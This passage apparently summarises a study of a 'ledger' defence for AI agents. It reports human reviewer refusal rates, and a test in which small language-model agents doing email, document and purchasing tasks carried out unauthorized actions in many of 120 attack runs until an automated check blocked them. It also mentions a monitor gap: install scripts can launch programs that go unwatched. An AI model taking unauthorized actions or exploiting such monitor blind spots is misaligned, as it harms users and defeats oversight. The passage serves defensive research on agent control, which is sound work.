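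The volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests even with the short description, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The volunteers' only job was to review requests, and half of the requests were harmful. A developer who approves many installs and almost never sees a malicious one is more like Anthropic's testers, so the ledger would probably work less well in ordinary use.

A separate test checked whether the program behind the ledger could find harmful combinations without human reviewers. Two small language models acted as agents in email, document and purchasing tasks. Without the check, they carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. When the program blocked anything it classified as harmful or couldn't assess, the numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

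That result depends on complete records. When some were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note about what is missing. A command such as `npm install` could produce many of these notes, because its script can start programs that the monitor doesn't follow.
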